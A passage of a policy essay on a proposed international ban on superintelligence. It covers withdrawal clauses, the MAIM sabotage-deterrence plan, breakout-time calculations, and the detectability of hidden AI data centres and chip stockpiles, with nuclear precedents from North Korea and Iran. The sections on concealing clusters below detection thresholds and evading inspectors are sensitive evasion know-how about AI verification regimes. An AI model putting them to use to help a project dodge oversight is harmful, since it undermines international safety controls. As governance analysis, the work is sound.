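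The withdrawal clause would affect that choice. If states were free to leave, one capable government that refused the surveillance could end the ban by withdrawing. If the treaty forbade withdrawal and the authority could enforce the rule, that government would have to persuade the others or resist by force. The reader's optimism is therefore most convincing for a ban that states can leave, and it would not reassure anyone who thinks that superintelligence would follow when the ban ended.

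### Caplan on free countries as a check

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a worldwide tyranny might last much longer than a national one.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions starved. Their regimes softened under less committed successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev's modest reforms ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

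Caplan thinks new leaders moderated these regimes mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials travelled, saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off such contact, as North Korea has, but it then learns little from the rest of the world. In the long run its freer neighbours overtake it and may become strong enough to remove it.

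Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no better-run country to compare it with, and the government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian blocs could be almost as stable, as in Orwell's *1984*, because none would make the others look bad.

But he doubts that better surveillance would make a tyranny last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from hidden sceptics inside the party. On this view, Barnett's police state would be a cruel way to enforce a ban, but it would become permanent only if it also eliminated the free countries outside it.

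An AI ban authority with a narrow job would leave those countries in place, but Caplan worries about how such a body might grow. He imagines governments replacing separate environmental treaties with a single comprehensive one, pressing holdouts to join, and setting up a global agency to run it. The agency would have to direct much of its members' domestic policy, and it might eventually become a political union. A body that inspected every large data centre would intervene in national economies in a similar way.

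In correspondence, Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin democratically, but said that if it later became totalitarian, no free country would remain outside to undermine it. His argument therefore favours a right to leave, because any country that can leave and govern itself differently could embarrass the rest.

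Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if that number falls to one.

In the earlier invented example, forbidding withdrawal cut the risk of catastrophe by 8.7 percentage points. If lasting totalitarianism were just as bad as that catastrophe, Caplan's figures imply that the rule would do net harm only if it made a single world government at least 35 percentage points more likely (8.7 ÷ 24.9 ≈ 0.35). Forbidding withdrawal seems unlikely to have so large an effect on its own. The 35-point threshold depends on the example's invented numbers and on Caplan's figures, which he says plainly are guesses.

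He also concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. He didn't think humanity was doomed when he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He also doubted that AI endangered his readers more than air travel did. Somebody who accepts his account of tyranny but thinks AI is much more dangerous than he did could reasonably support a ban.

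### The risk of tyranny without a ban

Supporters of a ban can reply that unrestricted development might concentrate power even more than enforcing a ban would. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and AI surveillance might make its government impossible to remove. If so, refusing a ban would not avoid the danger that Barnett and Caplan describe.

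Caplan thought a similar possibility was highly implausible. He argued that modern communications would keep a country from monopolizing a breakthrough long enough to subdue the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how a lead might grow too quickly for communications to prevent this. If a country handed all its AI research to AI systems, it could do far more research than its rivals' human scientists and turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. The strength of this reply depends on whether rivals could copy or steal the results in time.

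Barnett grants that AI's potential to enable totalitarianism is a decent argument for preventing it, but he thinks building a totalitarian state to do so would be self-defeating. He would accept a global police state as the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he found the evidence for such a catastrophe too abstract, and he was encouraged that GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed to understand and act on most of human morality. His judgment was about early systems, so it cannot by itself justify rejecting a ban on much more capable ones.

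He prefers measures that leave development legal, such as licences for deploying powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies. These would need much less policing than a ban. But insurance works by making a company pay for the harm it causes, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

### How deterrence by sabotage would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a plan to restrain AI development without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have ruined both.

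Suppose China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence. China would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of the system, so it would have reason to stop the project. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. If each government expects the other to stop it, neither has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, starting with the least violent:

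- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- secretly corrupting a training run or stealing the finished model
- openly attacking a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply through cyberspace
- bombing data centres or the power plants that serve them
- striking many data centres at once, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

A government could try to put its data centres out of rivals' reach by burying them. By one estimate, that would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site before it was finished.

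They write that all this could begin "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because governments would only have to recognize the situation they were already in. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, since armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid. They also expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force, so they accept the dilemma's third premise.

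MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. MAIM could therefore deter a government that would never find out who had sabotaged its computers.

MAIM is also more temporary than a ban, since Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. It relies on threats from rivals who object to a project, so it would do little to stop two powers that agreed to build superintelligence together. MAIM would therefore not be enough for someone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal no matter who builds it.

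### Whether rivals would know when to act

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that governments would behave as the plan predicts. They argue that AI development lacks features that made nuclear deterrence effective, because its red lines are unclear and outsiders can see little of it. Jason Ross Arnold raises a similar objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, arguing that a sudden advance could catch a rival unprepared.

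Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this would be about the last possible moment to respond. Developers are also likely to approach the line gradually, handing over more of the work to AI each month, so a rival could never identify the day they crossed it. Foreign spies would have to judge capabilities that the developers themselves often fail to predict.

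Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish an advance it has no way to detect, and it would need that threat to get the inspections that make detection possible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no country has wanted to test how destructive the attack would have to be.

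That example shows that a vague threat can deter a sudden and obvious act. It is less helpful for gradual progress inside a company's computers, which a government could honestly describe as ordinary software development.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could detect a factory or a data centre far more easily than a change in how researchers work. But the threat would then also hold back much useful AI, and if two powers enforced such limits on each other, they would have most of a ban without a treaty.

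### Delay and escalation

Even if rivals acted in time, sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model after an attack. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and development continued, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

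Suppose a project needs twelve months of uninterrupted work, and every six months its rivals manage one attack that destroys two months of progress. The project gains four months of progress in every six, so it finishes after eighteen months instead of twelve. A government that hoped to dominate the world might well accept the delay.

To deter such a government, its rivals might have to threaten targets beyond the project itself, for instance power stations or military bases. MIRI considers such threats much more likely to lead to war. Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and his colleagues add that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and they call the threats "unilateral and coercive".

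Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is coercive, so a threat to sabotage it is closer to self-defence. They argue that the dangers these critics describe exist in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to waiting for a rival to finish. Clear warnings and limited early attacks would at least give a developer the chance to stop before anyone bombed it.

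This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the alternative to MAIM is a peaceful race. It's less persuasive against supporters of a ban, who want to prevent the race and would use inspectors to reduce the chance of a mistaken attack.

### What a withdrawal clause changes if rivals can strike anyway

The dilemma's second premise is weaker if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how governments would behave, because a state that lawfully left a ban would still face threats of force. Its rivals would fear its data centres as much as before, and they would know from its notice of withdrawal when to start preparing.

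MAIM also changes the comparison between a leaky ban and a coercive one. Under MAIM, governments would spy on, sabotage and perhaps bomb one another even without a coercive ban, so the withdrawal clause would mainly affect who did these things and under what rules. Critics of a coercive ban sometimes write as if governments would otherwise leave one another alone.

Without a treaty, a government would decide for itself what counted as evidence and would probably try to keep its attacks secret. Under the MIRI draft, a state that took protective action would have to publish its purpose and targets and face a review afterwards. Those duties might be hard to enforce against a great power, but they would give other countries specific grounds to object. Countries without capable spies or missiles would have little influence over MAIM, whereas a treaty could at least let them see the evidence.

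A right to withdraw could make an attack on a state that leaves less likely, because its rivals could not accuse it of breaking a promise. In the earlier payoff example, a chance of attack above 10 per cent kept the first government in the ban. If lawful withdrawal reduced that chance from 15 per cent to 5, the same government would leave and build. A clause that still allowed force against states after they withdrew would have the opposite effect, if other states believed that somebody would use that force.

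The fourth premise, that a power to use force tends to widen, also applies to MAIM to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues combine MAIM with controls to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences, officials would check where the chips were, and chips could disable themselves after crossing a border without authorization. The leading powers could tighten these controls over time, and countries that had never joined an agreement couldn't protest by withdrawing from one.

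Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to push rivals towards inspections and enforceable agreements, because each would want proof that the other had stopped short of the line. Negotiators would then have to settle whether a party could withdraw and how much notice it must give.

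## How long a leaver would need, and how long others would have

A notice period protects the other members of an AI ban only if they can do something useful before the leaver builds superintelligence. Whether they can depends on four lengths of time:

- N, the notice period
- B, the breakout time
- D, the detection delay, which runs from the start of secret work until the other members discover it
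- R, the response time, which the others need to stop the work once they know about it

Suppose a government obeys the treaty until its notice period, N, ends, and then needs a breakout time, B, to build the banned AI. Other governments learn of its plans on the day it gives notice, so they have N + B to respond. That is enough if it is longer than R, the time they need. With 12 months' notice and a breakout time of one month, they have 13 months.

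If the government secretly starts early, the notice period doesn't protect the others. They begin to respond only after the detection delay, so they are safe only if B is longer than D + R. A cheating government has no reason to give notice until it has finished, because an announcement would make its rivals look harder.

How long the other members need depends on how they respond. Suppose sanctions would take two years to change a government's mind, while an air strike would take a month to prepare. With 13 months available, the other members would have time to strike but not for sanctions to work. A short breakout time therefore pushes them towards force. Anyone who relies on notice to avoid force has to show that N + B is longer than peaceful pressure takes to work.

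A government could also spend the notice period building data centres for permitted uses, unless the treaty made it give up its chips first. Those data centres might cut its breakout time to little more than the length of a training run.

### How quickly existing chips could do the work

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, which developers divide among many chips. The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, according to Scher and colleagues.

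If an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, the 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 7 hours and one of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. A run of 10²⁴ would take about 5 years on 16 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored buildings.

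Scher and colleagues put the 16-chip figure at two years, assuming 50 per cent use and less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At that precision, an H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Two years is still a long time to keep a prohibited project secret.

These figures cover a single successful run. A real project would also need experiments, data and testing, and some of its runs would fail. But a state could start from an existing powerful model and train it further. The draft limits such additional training to 10²³ operations, which 100,000 chips would reach in 42 minutes.

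Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, or whether any amount would be enough with present methods. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, supposes that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If that is roughly right, even a leading country with its whole industry intact would need years rather than weeks, starting from today. The 29-day figure applies to a country that already knows what to build.

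A country behind the leaders would first have to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

The draft's procedures could use up much of a short breakout time. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the member has 24 hours to let inspectors in. The deadlines for explanation and access add up to six days even if the council decides instantly, and in that time 100,000 chips could perform about 20 times the permitted number of operations. Inspectors already stationed at a declared data centre would notice much sooner, but someone would still have to make the operator stop.

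### Why better methods would shorten the breakout time

These training times would also fall if, as estimated, the computation needed for a given capability drops by two-thirds each year. Work that takes 100,000 chips 29 days now would take them under 10 days a year from now and about one day in three years. The 16-chip run, which would take 5 years if started now, would take 20 months if started in one year and less than 7 months if started in two. At that rate, a group using 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting about 18 months to start, and would be done about two and a half years from now instead of five.

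To keep the same protection, the ban authority would have to lower the 16-chip limit to five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three years. That would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

That is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Article VIII covers methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs. It also covers better chip designs, advances in chipmaking and ways of training across scattered small clusters. Any permitted run above 10²² operations would have to use techniques from an approved list, so a new technique in the code would be a sign that somebody had done restricted research.

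The threefold rate is an average, and actual progress may be much less regular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to developers' move from an older design to the transformer, on which current language models are based. Large jumps may therefore be rare, with years of small refinements between them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of average progress. If a similar jump came after a treaty was signed, the treaty's notice period could become too short with hardly any warning.

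The same study suggests that the gain may be only 20-fold at small scales, such as runs of 10¹⁶ operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. That is some reassurance about small projects, but 16 H100s would finish a run of that size in under two seconds. The runs that matter to a ban are millions of times larger, and the gains there might be much closer to the higher estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation, but lacked the data to test how the gains depend on scale.

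Enforcing the research restrictions would require monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and suggest interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside some organizations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including several aimed at secret projects. These measures might well expose a large laboratory, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

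### How nuclear breakout times compare

For nuclear weapons, breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, negotiators aimed to lengthen it from two or three months to about a year and keep it there. Building a usable weapon would take longer. So a government that still needed about a year to enrich enough uranium, and also served the NPT's three months' notice, would give other states well over a year.

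The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a state that already has bomb-grade metal could turn it into bomb components in seven to ten days, but the agency's goal is to detect a diversion of this material within a month. Such a state could therefore finish the components before anyone had detected the diversion, let alone responded to it. This gap is tolerable under the NPT partly because few non-nuclear members hold much of the material.

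A country with 100,000 working AI chips resembles a country with a stock of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, because it has already done the slow part. If it also knew how to build superintelligence, a three-month notice period like the NPT's would give the other members about four months in the 29-day example, compared with about 13 months under the MIRI draft's notice period.

### How long a country would need to replace its chips

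Removing a leaver's chips is meant to lengthen B, but how much it would depends on whether the country could replace them. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the world's existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, though they give no calculation for this. But their own draft would leave the industry running and most chips in use, so a leaver might smuggle chips out of other countries.

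The complexity of the chip industry supports a long estimate for a country starting from scratch. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, describe a supply chain spread across Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere, which China would have to reproduce at home. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the high-speed memory that advanced AI chips need. They think a factory for such chips would be too large and complex for any country to build secretly today.

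China is the best available test of how far a determined state can get. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports, estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. A data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to a report from November 2026. This suggests that China is well behind, but that data centre still has far more computing power than 16 chips.

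If China left a ban and still had its chip factories, it might need far less than a decade to replace the chips it had given up. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, with factories that could supply it for many years. Under their draft, members would need the council's unanimous approval to transfer chipmaking equipment, and the council could limit the world's annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

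### How well outsiders could find a hidden data centre

A state that wants to avoid inspectors could finish the work sooner by using more chips, but they would be easier to find. The run times below use the same assumptions as before, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgments about finding clusters of each size.

| H100 chips | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations | How hard to find |
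|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | Probably quite hard |

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why the difficulty rises so steeply below 10,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of coolers as a supermarket or hospital. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

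Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searched satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in that test. When a government actively conceals a site, they say, nobody can rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

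Electricity records could expose a site that looks ordinary from above, but a government could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. It adds that each year chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. If that trend and the threefold yearly gain from better methods both continued for five years, work that needs 130 megawatts now would need about 50 kilowatts. The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop both trends.

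Sales records may reveal more than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but they expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is worryingly high, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days. Most of the missing chips may be scattered among ordinary businesses, but nobody has shown this.

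Counting chips also gets harder the longer a ban is delayed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If a ban required every new chip to be tracked from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before it began.

People may be the best source of information about small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if a state split its project among small clusters. It also suggests using data-centre suppliers' records and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

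Most of this evidence concerns whether outsiders could find a site, but the timing condition depends on when they would find it. Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips and needs 9½ months for its run, while its rivals have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the site each month and need two months to respond. The rivals have to find it within the first 7½ months, and they have about a 55 per cent chance of doing so. If a year of better methods cut the run to a third of its length, they would have about five weeks to find it and a 12 per cent chance of success. The monthly chance is invented, but a year's gain in efficiency could turn a reasonable inspection system into a poor one.

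### Measurements that would settle the question

Governments could measure several of these times before they signed a treaty. They could measure the detection delay by hiding test data centres of different sizes and recording how long inspectors and intelligence agencies took to find them. Some should be underground and some should have their own power supply, since a government that planned to cheat would be unlikely to build in the open.

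A full comparison of factory records with the chips in declared buildings would show how many chips were missing. If that number fell from a million to 5,000, a state that had hidden all 5,000 would need about 19 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would give whistleblowers and inspectors much more time.

The ban authority could track efficiency by testing the best models trained with a fixed amount of computation each year. The MIRI draft already provides for testing permitted models. The tests would need to cover training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, because trends among the largest commercial models might not hold at the smaller scale a secret project could reach. The tests would still miss any method that had been kept secret.

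To estimate how long a country would need to replace its chips, engineers from chipmakers would have to draw up a detailed plan for building a factory without imports. They could check their estimate against China's progress. Exercises could show how quickly members can agree on sanctions or shut down a data centre, but not how quickly a determined government would give in. The record of past sanctions is a better guide to that.

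No government could safely measure how much computation it takes to build superintelligence, because the only sure way to find out is to build it. The ban's drafters would have to choose a notice period for withdrawal without knowing whether a state that left would need a month or ten years to build one.

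## What happened when North Korea left the nuclear treaty and Iran threatened to

Drafters can learn from nuclear history what governments have done when a member of a ban wanted to leave, but not how long superintelligence would take to build. North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and nobody attacked it for doing so. Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was still a member, and Iranian politicians have argued ever since about whether to leave.

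### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel on one occasion, producing about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. The agency's chemists tested samples from the plant at Yongbyon and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium it had really separated. In February 1993 the agency demanded to inspect both sites, and North Korea refused, saying they were military.

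On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the agency's demand for inspections, which it called biased. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether these were the extraordinary events Article X requires, but the treaty gave them no way to reject the notice.

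The agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection duties on 1 April and reported the breach to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let the inspectors in, but set no penalty for refusing.

Talks with American officials in New York achieved more. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it would suspend the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. In return, the United States assured North Korea that it would not threaten or use force, and agreed to continue the talks. The three-month notice period had worked as a bargaining deadline, but it helped the other members only because North Korea wanted something the United States was willing to discuss.

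### The war scare of 1994

The danger of war was greatest a year later, when North Korea was still a member of the treaty. In March 1994 it stopped inspectors from finishing their work at the Yongbyon plant. In May it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States started seeking UN sanctions, and North Korea said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

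William Perry, the US defence secretary, had his officers plan an attack on Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. They were confident they could destroy the site but feared that attacking it would start a war. Seoul, a city of about 10 million people, is some 50 kilometres from the border and within reach of North Korean artillery. In May, commanders told President Clinton that a full war would kill or wound an estimated 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days, not counting civilians. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had opposed a strike for this reason. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China.

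Perry preferred sanctions, but wanted to send reinforcements first in case North Korea carried out its threat. One option was to send about 10,000 more troops, with stealth aircraft and a carrier group. But North Korea might have mistaken the reinforcements for an invasion force and attacked before they were ready. On 16 June, Clinton and his advisers were discussing these options when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, would freeze the nuclear programme.

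Supporters of a ban without force usually propose sanctions instead. In 1994 the prospect of sanctions nearly led to war with North Korea, which had threatened to fight if anyone imposed them. A government that left an AI ban could make the same threat if it had the weapons to carry it out.

The two countries signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and the Yongbyon plant, let inspectors watch them and remain in the NPT. The United States promised to arrange two less dangerous power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The United States was in effect paying a treaty member not to leave, as in the hold-up problem.

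The deal kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger ones that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the 8,000 rods stayed in the country, in sealed containers. North Korea could still have extracted their plutonium within months, so the deal lengthened its breakout time much less than removing the rods would have.

### A withdrawal on one day's notice

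In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries in November. In December North Korea broke the agency's seals and expelled the agency's inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it owed the other members only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left to run. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

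Governments and lawyers disagreed about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect, but has no procedure for suspending one. If the 1993 suspension counted as a revocation, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice and could have left on 10 April 2003 at the earliest. Others argued that it had never left, because it had failed to notify every member or properly explain its reasons. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls the withdrawal illegal for lack of proper notice. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) notes that some UN documents still describe North Korea's formal status as uncertain.

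The other members chose not to settle whether North Korea was still a member. At their next meeting, in spring 2003, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that nobody had to rule on whether it still had a seat.

The two withdrawal dates, 11 January and 10 April, are 89 days apart. The gap hardly mattered in this case, because North Korea needed more than three years to test a bomb. Under an AI ban it could be decisive, since a country with 100,000 chips that already knew what to build might finish in a month. Drafters could close this loophole by adding one sentence that lets a member revoke its notice but not suspend it, and restarts the full notice period for any later withdrawal.

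### Why nobody attacked in 2003

The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, by 31 votes to none with two abstentions. The Council discussed the matter on 9 April. Its members expressed concern, but China opposed even a formal statement, and the Council did nothing more about the withdrawal for over three years.

President George W. Bush's government said it had no plans to attack North Korea. It faced the same North Korean artillery as Clinton had, and American intelligence thought North Korea might already have one or two bombs. The United States was also about to invade Iraq. From August 2003 it held talks with North Korea, which China hosted and South Korea, Japan and Russia joined.

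North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods, and ordered governments to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in its weapons programmes. The Council acted under the article of the UN Charter that covers measures short of force. It also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT, but North Korea has never done so.

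The UN Security Council took three years and nine months to impose sanctions after North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and it acted because North Korea had tested a bomb. Members of an AI ban would need to respond before the equivalent of that test.

Later sanctions were much tougher but did not stop the programme. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

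A rule against leaving the NPT would probably have made little difference. By 2003 the UN Security Council had known for ten years that North Korea was breaking its inspection duties and had not punished it, and an unlawful exit would have been one more breach. The right to leave also does little to explain why North Korea escaped attack. American officials worried about the danger to Seoul and about existing bombs, and there is little sign that they felt bound by Article X.

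### Israel and the United States bomb a member

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and once accepted unusually close inspection. In Báo Mới's *Vì sao IAEA không thể tiếp cận các cơ sở hạt nhân*, Iran's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency recalls the agency's head reporting in 2018 that inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had put about 2,000 seals on equipment and material. Those inspections were part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreement's limits and restricted the inspectors.

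On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its duties by failing to cooperate with an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days.

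Israel must have prepared such a large operation well before the board's vote, so the order of events doesn't show that the finding of breach led to the attack. The finding may have made the attack easier to justify, but did not authorize it. The board can report a country to the Security Council but cannot permit the use of force.

Inspectors could no longer see Iran's most dangerous material. According to the agency, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but reaching 60 per cent takes roughly 99 per cent of the enrichment work. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending inspectors' access. Iran has since let them visit some undamaged sites, such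 as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones.

By destroying equipment, force may therefore have lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, but it may also have made it harder for others to discover that Iran had started. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with much confidence.

### How UN sanctions returned despite the veto

The UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 agreement had lifted came back in September 2025. Normally Russia or China could have vetoed them, but the Security Council had decided in 2015 that if a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August, and the Council did not vote to continue the relief. Russia and China refused to accept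 the result.

Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto for nuclear violations, and the Soviet Union had refused. The 2015 mechanism was a cleverer solution because it kept the veto but let accusers who held one use it to stop the Council from blocking sanctions. Members of an AI ban could similarly agree at the outset that certain sanctions would begin automatically when a state gave notice of withdrawal while keeping its chips, and would continue unless the Security Council voted to stop them. That would avoid a delay like the three years and nine months the Council took to impose sanctions on North Korea.

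But Russia and China had agreed to the arrangement for a limited time and for another country, and would be less likely to accept it for themselves. The sanctions also failed to achieve their aim in Iran, because the inspectors did not regain access to the bombed sites.

Iranian officials had warned that their country might leave the NPT if the sanctions returned, but it stayed.

### War in 2026 and the first withdrawal bill

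The United States and Israel began a second and much larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Báo Mới reports that it lasted 40 days and that its targets included a uranium ore processing plant and the heavy-water complex at Arak. Iran's envoy to the UN says an American naval blockade began on 13 April, according to Kurir's *PREDSTAVNIK IRANA U UN*. Mehr News' *Iran UN envoy warns on military use of AI* reports his claim that the attacks killed more than 5,000 Iranians, a figure that comes only from Iran's government.

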